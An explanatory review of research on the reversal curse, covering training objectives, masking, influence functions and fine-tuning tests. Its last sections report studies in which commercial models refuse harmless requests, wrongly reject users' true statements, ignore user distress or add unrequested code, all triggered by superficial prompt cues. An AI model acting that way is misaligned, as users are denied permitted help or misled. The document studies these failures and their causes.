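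GLM was pretrained on blank infilling, which may have given that objective an advantage. So the researchers also adapted Llama models, which had been trained only on next-token prediction. Their method, BICO, hides about 15% of the tokens and trains the model to predict them from both earlier and later text. Half of the training steps still use ordinary next-token prediction, and at test time the model reads from left to right as usual.

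All the models trained on Berglund and colleagues' invented people, with the name always first. The table gives the percentage of exact answers.

| Model | Objective | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Next-token | 69 | 0 |
| GLM-2B | Blank infilling | 72 | 88 |
| GLM-10B | Next-token | 72 | 0 |
| GLM-10B | Blank infilling | 63 | 74 |
| Llama-7B | Next-token | 67 | 0 |
| Llama-7B | BICO | 70 | 68 |
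| Llama-13B | Next-token | 59 | 0 |
| Llama-13B | BICO | 66 | 72 |

Changing the objective raised the reverse score by about 70 points or more in every model. Adding parameters had no effect under next-token training and no consistent effect under the other objectives.

The benefit was narrow, though. When the training sentences put the description first and the test asked for the description of a named person, neither blank infilling nor BICO solved the problem. BICO made the right descriptions more probable but barely increased the number of correct answers. On school mathematics problems that give the final answer and ask for an unknown quantity, BICO raised Llama-7B's score only from 5.3% to 6.5%.

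### Reading the text backwards

In 2024 Golovneva and colleagues proposed reverse training, which keeps the next-token loss and gives the model each text twice:

1. A program finds the names in a text.
2. It reverses the order of the words but keeps each name intact.
3. The model trains on both the original and the reversed version.

The sentence about Sal Gougis becomes roughly "Montgomery of parent the is, Chichester in live to used who, Sal Gougis". The model is now trained to predict the parent after the child.

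When the training text is reversed, keeping long names intact is essential. On a toy task with made-up names, reversing the order of all the words gave 96% accuracy for two-word names but 2% for five-word names, while keeping names intact gave 100% for both. A simpler version, which needs no name detector, cuts the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reverses the order of the chunks.

Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on facts about invented people, written in both normal and reversed word order. The reversal kept either whole names or random chunks of text intact. When the facts gave the name first, the model's accuracy at recalling them in the opposite direction rose from 0% to 90% with whole names and 99% with random chunks. When the facts gave the description first, accuracy rose from 4% to only 6% with whole names but to 70% with random chunks, probably because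 only the chunks could keep long descriptions in their normal word order.

Reverse training also helped in pretraining. A 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained on one trillion tokens in both directions, and a comparison model was trained with the same computation on two trillion tokens forwards. Given a celebrity's parent and ten attempts, the reverse-trained model named the celebrity 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the forward-trained model. However, its average score on standard benchmarks was slightly lower, at 47.6% compared with 49.4%.

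In one of their experiments, reverse training taught the model to recall names from biographical details but did not remove over-specification. They applied reverse training to biographies of 100,000 invented people, then asked the model for a person's full name. It was right 99% of the time when given all six details from the biography, but 0% of the time when given only the birth date. Some people will share a birth date, which lowers the best possible score, but not to zero. In the reversed biographies, the name came after all the other details, and the model had learned to produce it only from several of them together.

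### Hiding words at random

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe reversal as part of a broader problem. The probability of two items appearing together can be calculated in either order:

p(A) · p(B | A) = p(B) · p(A | B)

Next-token training on "A is B" fits only p(A) p(B | A). This equals p(B) p(A | B) for any true probability distribution, but a network can learn the first product perfectly and still estimate p(A | B) poorly.

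The proposed remedy is to hide a random share of the tokens, drawn evenly from 0 to 100% each time, and train the model to predict them from the rest. Older masked models such as BERT hide a fixed 15%. At that rate, all three tokens of a three-token name are hidden together only 0.3% of the time (0.15³), so the model can usually complete the name from the part it can see. With a variable share, the whole name is hidden 25% of the time.

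On a toy retrieval task, Kitouni and colleagues found that next-token training scored 100% forwards and 0% in reverse. Masking at a fixed rate scored about 20% in both directions, and masking at a variable rate scored 100% in both. They then tried to recover names from birth dates, using 10,000 invented biographies. Variable masking scored 68% and next-token training scored 0%. Golovneva and colleagues got 0% with reverse training, but their dataset was ten times the size, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The difference still makes sense, because random masking often hides the other details and leaves the birth date visible.

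The gains were much smaller on real Wikipedia passages. A 100-million-parameter model scored 14% forwards and 4.3% in reverse with next-token training, and 11% and 7.9% with variable masking. Mistral 7B, fine-tuned with next-token training, scored 21% and 5.2%. It had seventy times as many parameters and extensive pretraining, but scored barely higher in reverse than the small model trained with the same objective.

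### Masked copies for ordinary models

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, used masking without altering the network. They give the model a prompt containing a document with some words hidden, then train it to write out the original, hiding different words each time. The model still predicts one token at a time from left to right, so this is next-token training on rearranged text, much like reverse training.

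The tests used 100 invented biographies and 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. Forward questions, such as asking for a person's employer, follow the order of the text, and backward questions go against it. Each score is the percentage of words in the correct answer that appeared in the model's answer.

| Model and training | Biographies, forward | Biographies, backward | News events, forward | News events, backward |
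|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, standard | 3 | 0 | 29 | 23 |
| Llama 3B, masked copies | 97 | 74 | 97 | 91 |
| Llama 8B, standard | 12 | 0 | 38 | 28 |
| Llama 8B, standard with paraphrases | 96 | 0 | 69 | 40 |
| Llama 8B, reverse training | 18 | 1 | 61 | 43 |
| Llama 8B, masked copies | 97 | 60 | 98 | 93 |

Training with masked copies worked at least as well as training with paraphrases on forward questions and far better on backward ones, and it didn't require rewording the documents. Two Qwen models showed the same overall pattern. The 3-billion-parameter Llama trained with masked copies easily beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama with standard training. When both were trained with masked copies, the larger model had no clear advantage.

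Reverse training did poorly here, giving Llama 8B a reverse score of about 13% on the invented people from Berglund and colleagues' dataset, compared with the 90% that Golovneva and colleagues reported for Llama-2 7B. The two studies used different models, training settings and scoring, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the gap.

The forward scores are the most relevant to over-specification because each biography gives several facts in a row, so a question about someone's employer leaves out the birth date and college that came before it in training. Standard training failed on these questions, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's larger experiment, and training with masked copies nearly eliminated the failure. But the questions also changed the form of the request, so the gain doesn't come only from coping with missing detail.

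### Why masked diffusion models reverse better

Masked diffusion models use random masking from the start of pretraining. They generate text by starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps, in any order. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (ICML 2026) compared two of them with three next-token models after fine-tuning on facts stated in one order. On one set of facts, all five models scored at least 83% in the trained order. In reverse, the diffusion models LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B scored 81.5% and 35% respectively, while none of the next-token models exceeded 3%. Dream may have scored lower because its developers converted it from a next-token model.

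It may seem obvious that a model trained to fill in "___ is B" could answer the reverse question. But the test is "B is ___", where the blank comes after B instead of before it. The researchers explain the transfer with a one-layer model, in which the contribution of B to the score for A is

attention from the blank to B × strength of the link from B to A

Next-token training on "A is B" strengthens only the link from A to B. Masked training sometimes hides A, which strengthens the link from B to A as well. In this model the strength of the link does not depend on where B stands, so the network can use the same link to answer the reverse question, provided the blank still attends to B. The researchers prove that attention in the two positions tends to be similar, but the proof relies on assumptions about the network's vectors that they acknowledge nobody has established for practical models.

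Their best evidence comes from changing how a one-layer model represents position while keeping the objective and data the same. On sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with a method that adds position to each token's vector, 43% with the rotary method common in current language models, and 99.8% with a method that only adjusts attention according to distance. All three scored at least 98% in the trained order. A one-layer next-token model scored 0% in reverse, so masking made reversal possible, but how often it worked depended on how the model represented position.

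### Next-token training with an identity bridge

The main evidence that next-token training is not a hard limit comes from Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They kept the usual objective and added training sentences that link a person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They never trained on reversed facts, and the added sentences contain no information about who is married to whom.

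Ma and colleagues proved that this can work in a one-layer transformer whose prompt is a person and a relation. They fixed the attention so that the person and the relation count equally, and made the vector for "wife" the exact opposite of the vector for "husband". If the model trains only on facts like "Alice's husband is Bob", it gives every possible wife of Bob the same score. Adding the identity sentences to the training data makes it give the correct wife the highest score.

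The proof relies on gradient descent's tendency to favour weight matrices with a small nuclear norm, which Huang, Zhu and colleagues used to explain out-of-context reasoning. A simplified case with one couple shows why this helps. Suppose training requires a link of strength 1 from Alice to Bob, and let x be the strength of the untrained link from Bob to Alice.

| Training data | Alice to Alice | Alice to Bob | Bob to Alice | Bob to Bob | Nuclear norm, for x from 0 to 1 |
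|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage facts only | 0 | 1 | x | 0 | 1 + x |
| With identity sentences | 1 | 1 | x | 1 | √(4 + (1 − x)²) |

In the first row, the norm is smallest when x is 0, so the model doesn't learn the reversed link. In the second row, the norm is smallest when x is 1, because the identity sentences make a matrix with the reversed link simpler than one without it.

The plain version of the bridge failed in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly paired couples, and adding sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" never led it to reverse the marriages. They had to rewrite the bridge to teach the model three things: the name of Alice's husband is Bob, the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and the name of Bob is Bob. With six copies of the first kind of sentence for each copy of the others, the model correctly named about half of the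 wives when given the husband, compared with almost none when it was trained on the marriage facts alone. A parent–child version gave similar results.

Even then, success was fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers but about 10% for three-token names. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's weights small. Many errors came from a shortcut in which the model copied the name in the question, answering, for example, that Bob's wife is Bob.

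A 50% success rate refutes the claim that next-token training cannot produce reversal without reversed examples. The method is less impressive as a remedy, because someone must know which relation people will ask about in reverse and write extra sentences for every couple. The added sentence about the wife of Alice's husband also trains the model to answer "wife" questions with Alice's name, although Bob's name never comes before hers.

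### One two-way fact or two one-way facts?

A model that answers in both directions may still not store a fact in a form it can use from either end. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined this on four benchmarks:

- Simple Reversal has 1,000 invented items linked by 20 relations.
- Nonsense Entities compares made-up things, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon".
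- Fictional Celebrity uses the invented people from Berglund and colleagues.
- Semantic Structure arranges nonsense words in a hierarchy of categories, like dogs and mammals.

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared next-token training, BERT-style masking and the masked copies used by Pan and colleagues. Next-token training scored near zero throughout, even though the training data gave many other facts in both orders. In Simple Reversal, about 19,800 facts appeared in both orders and only 200 in one. This largely answers the objection that Berglund and colleagues included too few facts in both orders (thirty), at least for small models trained from scratch on this benchmark.

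The table gives reverse accuracy for the three benchmarks with exact figures.

| Benchmark | BERT-style masking | Masked copies | Either, if the model never has to fill in the first item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The two middle columns don't compare the objectives fairly, because on the two language benchmarks the masking results come from BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the masked-copy results come from Gemma-3 4B, which has about twelve times as many. They do show that a much smaller model with a suitable objective can succeed where a larger next-token model fails.

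The last column shows what the successful training depended on. When Coda-Forno and colleagues hid the relation and B in facts such as "A > B", but never A, the models could not produce A from B. In another test, seeing B in every training example was not enough for a masked model to learn to produce it. The model never had to predict B in training, and it scored 0% when asked for B after A, the same order as in the training text.

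Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the networks' internal vectors for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, although they should be closely related if a model stored one two-way fact. A simple classifier also could not reliably distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with certain other facts. They conclude that the models probably store two one-way facts. Their tests could have missed a more complicated connection, and their two measurements give conflicting results about which objective groups facts more strongly by subject.

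The one-layer theory of masked diffusion supports a similar explanation, because it has separate links from A to B and from B to A, and masking trains both. These objectives may therefore succeed by training the model in more directions, without making it better at inferring a direction it wasn't trained in. The identity bridge is a partial exception, because the model was trained to produce Alice's name, but never from Bob's name.

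### Would a new objective fix over-specification?

None of these studies repeats the Macondo test. The closest tests are recovering names from birth dates and answering forward questions about biographies, and masking does better on both.

The training targets suggest which remedies might work. Reverse training would teach a model to predict Sal Gougis after both Montgomery and Chichester, but never after Montgomery without Chichester. Masked copies don't directly teach this either, because the model writes out the full sentence and has already written "Chichester" by the time it reaches the child's name. But masked copies still greatly improved performance on the biography questions, so a model can learn to answer without a detail that preceded every answer in training.

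Masked diffusion does provide the practice. Suppose the parent, town and child are one token each, and the share of hidden tokens varies evenly from 0 to 100%. The town and the child are then both hidden, with the parent visible, in one copy out of twelve:

∫ t² (1 − t) dt from 0 to 1 = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

In those copies, the model has to name the child from the parent alone. This would also help with Macondo's larger families, because the model could not use a hidden description to tell siblings apart. The approach may still fail, because the test sentences leave the clause out instead of replacing it with blanks. LLaDA-8B would be a practical model for this experiment because its weights are public and it is about the size of Mistral 7B.

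## Do fine-tuning tests predict what large pretrained models do?

Testing LLaDA-8B on Macondo would mean fine-tuning it on invented facts, which is how researchers produced most of the failures described so far. A fair objection to this method is that a pretrained model can fit a small dataset by adjusting to its exact sentences. GPT-2 XL, for example, went through 1,500 sentences about Macondo fifty times. Pretraining text is far larger, and it connects facts to one another. A real film director appears in reviews, interviews and award lists, which give a model several ways to arrive at the name, while the invented director Daphne Barrington appears only in the sentences that researchers wrote about her.

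Berglund and colleagues list fine-tuning and synthetic data among the limitations of their main experiment, and say they did not test pretraining because of the cost. Max H raised a version of the same objection on LessWrong, predicting that order would matter less for facts learned in pretraining.

Models trained from scratch also fail to generalise, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause. Allen-Zhu and Li's models saw biographies during pretraining, but couldn't answer questions about people who each had only one biography in the training data. They also couldn't work back from an attribute to a name. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports a similar result for relationships between people or things. With enough training data, models abruptly went from never applying a relation to new cases to doing so almost perfectly, but they still failed at reversal.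 The paper attributes this mainly to left-to-right prediction rather than a failure to learn what the relations mean.

But these experiments used controlled, mostly artificial training text. They don't show what happens when a large model learns a fact from ordinary text.

### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on real facts by asking it to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent. Because it might name a sibling, they asked ten times and counted a success if it named the celebrity at least once. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs, and single attempts succeeded 28% of the time on average.

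The list of pairs exaggerates the gap because it contains only parents whom GPT-4 had already named, which makes the model's forward score 100% by construction. But this selection can't explain the whole gap. The 1,573 pairs are 79% of the 2,000 parents that 1,000 celebrities would have. Even if GPT-4 could have named the celebrity for every parent left off the list, its reverse score over all 2,000 would have been only about 47%.

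Other explanations are harder to rule out. Some parents share their names with many other people, so the question may not identify one family. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, and its prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when unsure. Berglund and colleagues checked whether privacy training explained the result by testing Llama-1 models without such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

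The biggest gap in the evidence is that GPT-4's training text is unpublished. Berglund and colleagues suspect it seldom puts the parent before the celebrity. If so, GPT-4 often failed to infer the rare order from the common one. But GPT-4 may also recall poorly when prompted with a rare name, whatever order the training text used. The researchers say the experiment is not a direct test of the reversal curse and call their conclusions tentative.

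The reverse direction was harder in this test, as in the fine-tuning experiments, but the difference was smaller. Fine-tuned GPT-3 almost never reversed an invented fact, while GPT-4 reversed a third of the real ones. The test cannot show whether GPT-4 had read those facts in both orders or had generalised.

### Tracing answers back to pretraining text

A different approach is to ask which training documents make a pretrained model give a particular answer. Removing documents one by one and retraining would be far too expensive, so Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated the effect mathematically. This is the study that Owain Evans cited in the LessWrong discussion. Its central formula is approximately:

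influence = ∇ log p(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ log p(training passage)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest. H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. A passage has high influence if the weight change that makes it more probable also makes the answer more probable. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would raise the answer's log-likelihood by 1, which multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7.

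Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four pretrained models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most of their experiments they scanned at least 10 million passages of pretraining text. Influences above 0.1 were rare, and in the eight cases they plotted, no passage reached 1. The models had evidently learned each of these answers from many passages, whereas in Macondo one sentence supplies the whole fact.

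The influential passages became more abstract as the models grew. One test used a word problem about selling hair clips. A highly influential passage for the smallest model came from a court case about the clips on a lift cable, which shared only the word "clips" with the problem. The top passages for the largest model contained mathematical working. Grosse and colleagues also translated two English prompts into Korean and Turkish. The English passages that had influenced the smallest model's answers had almost no influence on the translated versions, but this influence across languages increased with model size.

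This supports the claim that larger models learn more abstractly, although much of the evidence comes from reading examples. Model size matters less for simple facts. When the prompt asked how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model's influential passages often contained the answer.

Word order still mattered in the largest model. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the influential passages consistently mentioned the office before George Washington's name. Sentences in the opposite order must be common in pretraining text, so they should have ranked among the most influential passages if they helped.

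Grosse and colleagues wrote sentences about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and estimated how much training on each would help a model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Putting the name first sharply reduced the influence. The remaining influence came from the name alone, since deleting the words about the presidency made no difference.

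The same thing happened with translation. One passage of English followed by Mandarin had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin prompt. Putting the Mandarin first reduced the influence to 0.030, not much above the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

They propose an explanation based on the network's layers. A model starts processing the words it has read in the lower layers, but works out the details of its next prediction in the upper layers. Training on "George Washington was the first President" therefore changes how the lower layers represent Washington, while answering "Who was the first President?" requires the upper layers to produce his name. Unless the layers share weights, learning the first does not directly produce the second, and adding parameters alone would not change this.

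The method estimates the effect of a small change to the finished weights, so the Astrobia result is closer to one tiny step of fine-tuning than to a whole pretraining run, and the objection to fine-tuning applies to it too. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to reverse facts through larger changes that the method can't detect. The George Washington result is better evidence about pretraining, because the passages came from the real training text. The Astrobia rewordings are mildly encouraging about over-specification, since they suggest that a fact can carry over to different wording even when it doesn't carry over to the opposite order.

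### Reversed questions in newer models

Calderon and colleagues avoided several weaknesses of the celebrity test. They dropped a Wikipedia fact if a web search check found that any of their questions about it had several possible answers. This removes the problem of parents with common names.

Without reasoning, GPT-5 scored only about nine points lower on reversed questions than on direct ones. The comparison covers only facts that it could produce in the original order, which again favours direct questions. But it could produce nearly all the facts in that order, so leaving out the rest cannot have had much effect.

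The nine-point gap is far smaller than GPT-4's gap on celebrities. The difference isn't evidence of progress, because the two tests used different facts and Calderon and colleagues chose their questions more carefully. Wikipedia facts often appear elsewhere on the web, sometimes in the opposite order. The result does show that the near-zero scores of the complete reversal curse poorly predict how a leading model handles documented facts.

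### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

If fine-tuning tests exaggerate the failure, part of the reason may be that the invented facts are isolated. Lampinen and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. They compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash with prompting it, and scored the model by which of several answers it gave the highest probability. Most of their datasets used nonsense words so that the model could not rely on its earlier training.

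| Training data | Test | After fine-tuning | With the facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 sentences about Berglund and colleagues' invented people | Reversal | Near zero | Almost perfect |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", ten copies each | Reversal | Lower | Somewhat better |
| 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Deduction | Above chance | Much better |
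| 2,200 short articles about 110 linked categories | Reversal and deduction | Above chance on reversals | Moderately better |

The prompt did better even though it held only an eighth of the documents for the largest datasets. But it had little advantage on the hardest test, which gave the model a single fact about a category and asked for everything that followed from it.

The score in the first row is near zero, whereas a model that had learned nothing about the reversed facts would score about 25% by guessing among the four names. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the description. Fine-tuning on a small dataset had taught it to produce those names, which did not include the correct ones. Such a strong bias comes from the design of the dataset and is unlikely to show what pretraining does.

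On the linked categories, by contrast, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues built this test from a hierarchy of real animals and objects, replacing the words with nonsense so that the facts still fitted together as real facts do. They suggest that the model could use related facts to make the reversal. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which would help it connect eagles back to birds.

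This is the strongest reason to doubt that tests on isolated facts predict what happens to well-connected ones. It applies less to facts about a private person mentioned in one obituary, because those facts have few connections in the pretraining data, just as the facts in Macondo do.

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, a follow-up by Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), separated the two cases in a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. What they call a non-strict reversal can also be answered from other trained facts, while a strict reversal can be answered only by reversing the original fact. They also corrected the bias towards certain names by training the model to output every invented name at random, without a description.

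The strict reversals remained hard. After training to reason before answering, the model scored well above chance because it could suggest names and check them. But it often checked them wrongly, and it scored well below what it achieved with the facts in its prompt. On deductions from two facts, the same training worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt. So the bias towards certain names does not explain the whole reversal failure, which also occurred in a newer model.

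### What added inferences teach

Lampinen and colleagues also used the model's ability to draw inferences from its prompt to improve its training data. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse single sentences, or gave it the whole dataset and asked what followed from each document, then added the results to the fine-tuning data. On the invented people, this raised accuracy on reversals from near zero to almost the level reached with the facts in the prompt. On the linked categories, it often worked better than putting the facts in the prompt.

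The added text helped both Gemini 1.5 Flash and a smaller version with 8 billion parameters. Model size mattered more when the facts were in the prompt. On some tests, the smaller model did worse with the facts in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage of prompting over fine-tuning may therefore depend on scale.

Splitting documents into single sentences increased the benefit of the added text. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that when earlier sentences already make a fact easy to predict, the model learns little from it. This resembles over-specification, in which surrounding detail helps the model predict the text. But without the added inferences, splitting sometimes lowered scores on the linked categories.

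Adding inferences to the training data is a practical way to teach a model a known set of facts, but the model may have just learned more answers rather than learned to generalise. Chaudhry and colleagues think their version of the method improved performance on strict reversals mostly because the generated text contained the test questions. When they then fine-tuned the model on a second dataset without added inferences, the method gave no measurable improvement over plain fine-tuning. The benefit of training the model to reason did carry over to the second dataset.

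Fine-tuning generalised more broadly when Lampinen and colleagues taught a procedure instead of facts. They invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, such as turning *b* to the power *x* into *x* to the power *b*, and held back some combinations of rules from training. The fine-tuned model handled the new combinations about as well as new examples of familiar ones. When there were few examples, putting them in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary.

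### False cues in commercial models

Fine-tuning is also part of post-training, in which companies use many smaller datasets to teach a model to answer questions, write code or refuse dangerous requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found a good deal of narrow learning in models trained this way, which suggests that it isn't limited to laboratory tests. For example, when a user asks Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, the model answers that this is incorrect and that the right answer is 5 + 8 = 13.

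They found such cases with an automated search:

1. A program picks up to five features of a prompt, such as its language, topic or style.
2. A language model writes a prompt with those features.
3. The model under test answers, and another model scores how clearly the answer shows an unwanted behaviour.
4. Features from high-scoring prompts become more likely to be picked in the next round.

The table gives the percentage of the 75 prompts from each finished search that produced the unwanted behaviour.

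| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring distress or other needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
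| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

The search looked for prompts that make a model fail, so a score of 100 does not mean that the model refuses every harmless request. But the failures were repeatable. Murray and colleagues reworded the worst prompts from nine searches in 20 ways each and sampled 100 answers to every version, and most of the average failure rates were still in the tens of percent.

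Small details in how a question is written could matter a great deal. Haiku wrongly rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never rejected "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or the original question with brackets around the sum. Haiku can plainly do the sum, so something in the form of the original question must trigger the error.

The companies do not publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, a model that the research institute Ai2 built from Llama 3.1 and released with its data. They searched the roughly 940,000 training examples for answers like the faulty ones, then counted which features the prompts shared. For example, Tülu 3 tends to write unrequested code when a prompt uses elaborate vocabulary, and 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in the training data are in one coding dataset.

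Another cue came from about 250 examples that taught the model to correct false claims about inventions, such as when a user asked when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues checked the cause by retraining models on different mixtures of examples. Removing some of the corrections reduced the error, as did adding questions about real inventions with straightforward answers. Every retrained model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

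The cues are irrelevant to what users want, but they helped predict the training data. More than 100,000 examples paired a two-part mathematics problem with an answer ending "I hope it is correct", and 93% of problems in that format had the phrase. A model that learned to end such answers with the phrase was fitting its data well, as GPT-2 XL may have been with Macondo's descriptions. When Murray and colleagues deleted the phrase from the data, the retrained model never used it.

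### Three sizes of Tülu 3

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples, which makes it a better test of size than a comparison between companies. Murray and colleagues added a cue to ordinary prompts and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. They tried three cues:

- Malay or Indonesian text, which led to unusually short answers.
- The words "Write a Python function", which led the model to give code without an introduction.
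- A character's backstory in a mathematics problem, which led to a particular layout for the solution.

All three models learned to follow the false cues. The smallest did so most consistently, but there was no steady decline with size. A fiftyfold increase in parameters may have weakened some of these habits without removing them. The comparison covers only three cues, and the rest of the training was similar but not identical. Later reinforcement learning did not reliably help either, as it made the 8-billion-parameter model follow some cues more and others less.

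### How learned behaviours differ from learned facts

This experiment shows that fine-tuning at production scale can tie a large model's behaviour to irrelevant details. It is weaker evidence about facts, because a fact such as Montgomery being Sal Gougis's child is true in every context, while refusing a request or writing code is right only in some. A model therefore has to use something in the prompt to decide when to refuse or write code, and Murray and colleagues point out that the training examples rarely show where a behaviour stops being appropriate.

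The errors also tend to go in opposite directions, since an over-specified fact fails to appear when a familiar detail is missing, while a badly learned behaviour appears where it should not because a familiar detail is present. Training on just 220 examples about its own identity was enough to make Tülu 3 sometimes claim that Ai2 had made other companies' models too.

Behaviours are probably easier to correct with data than rare facts are. A developer who notices that Tülu 3 denies real inventions can add examples of real inventions without listing every one that users might mention. For a rare fact, the developer needs either new text about that fact or training that changes how the model learns such facts.

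Extra context weakened the false cues. Tülu 3 rejected fewer true inventions when other exchanges came before the question, even when those exchanges were examples of rejecting false claims. Anthropic's published system prompts, the long instructions its Claude models receive before a conversation, also greatly reduced the failures the search had found. Murray and colleagues suggest that Tülu 3 had learned to reject inventions in short questions with nothing before them, which would mean that the failure was itself tied to its training context.
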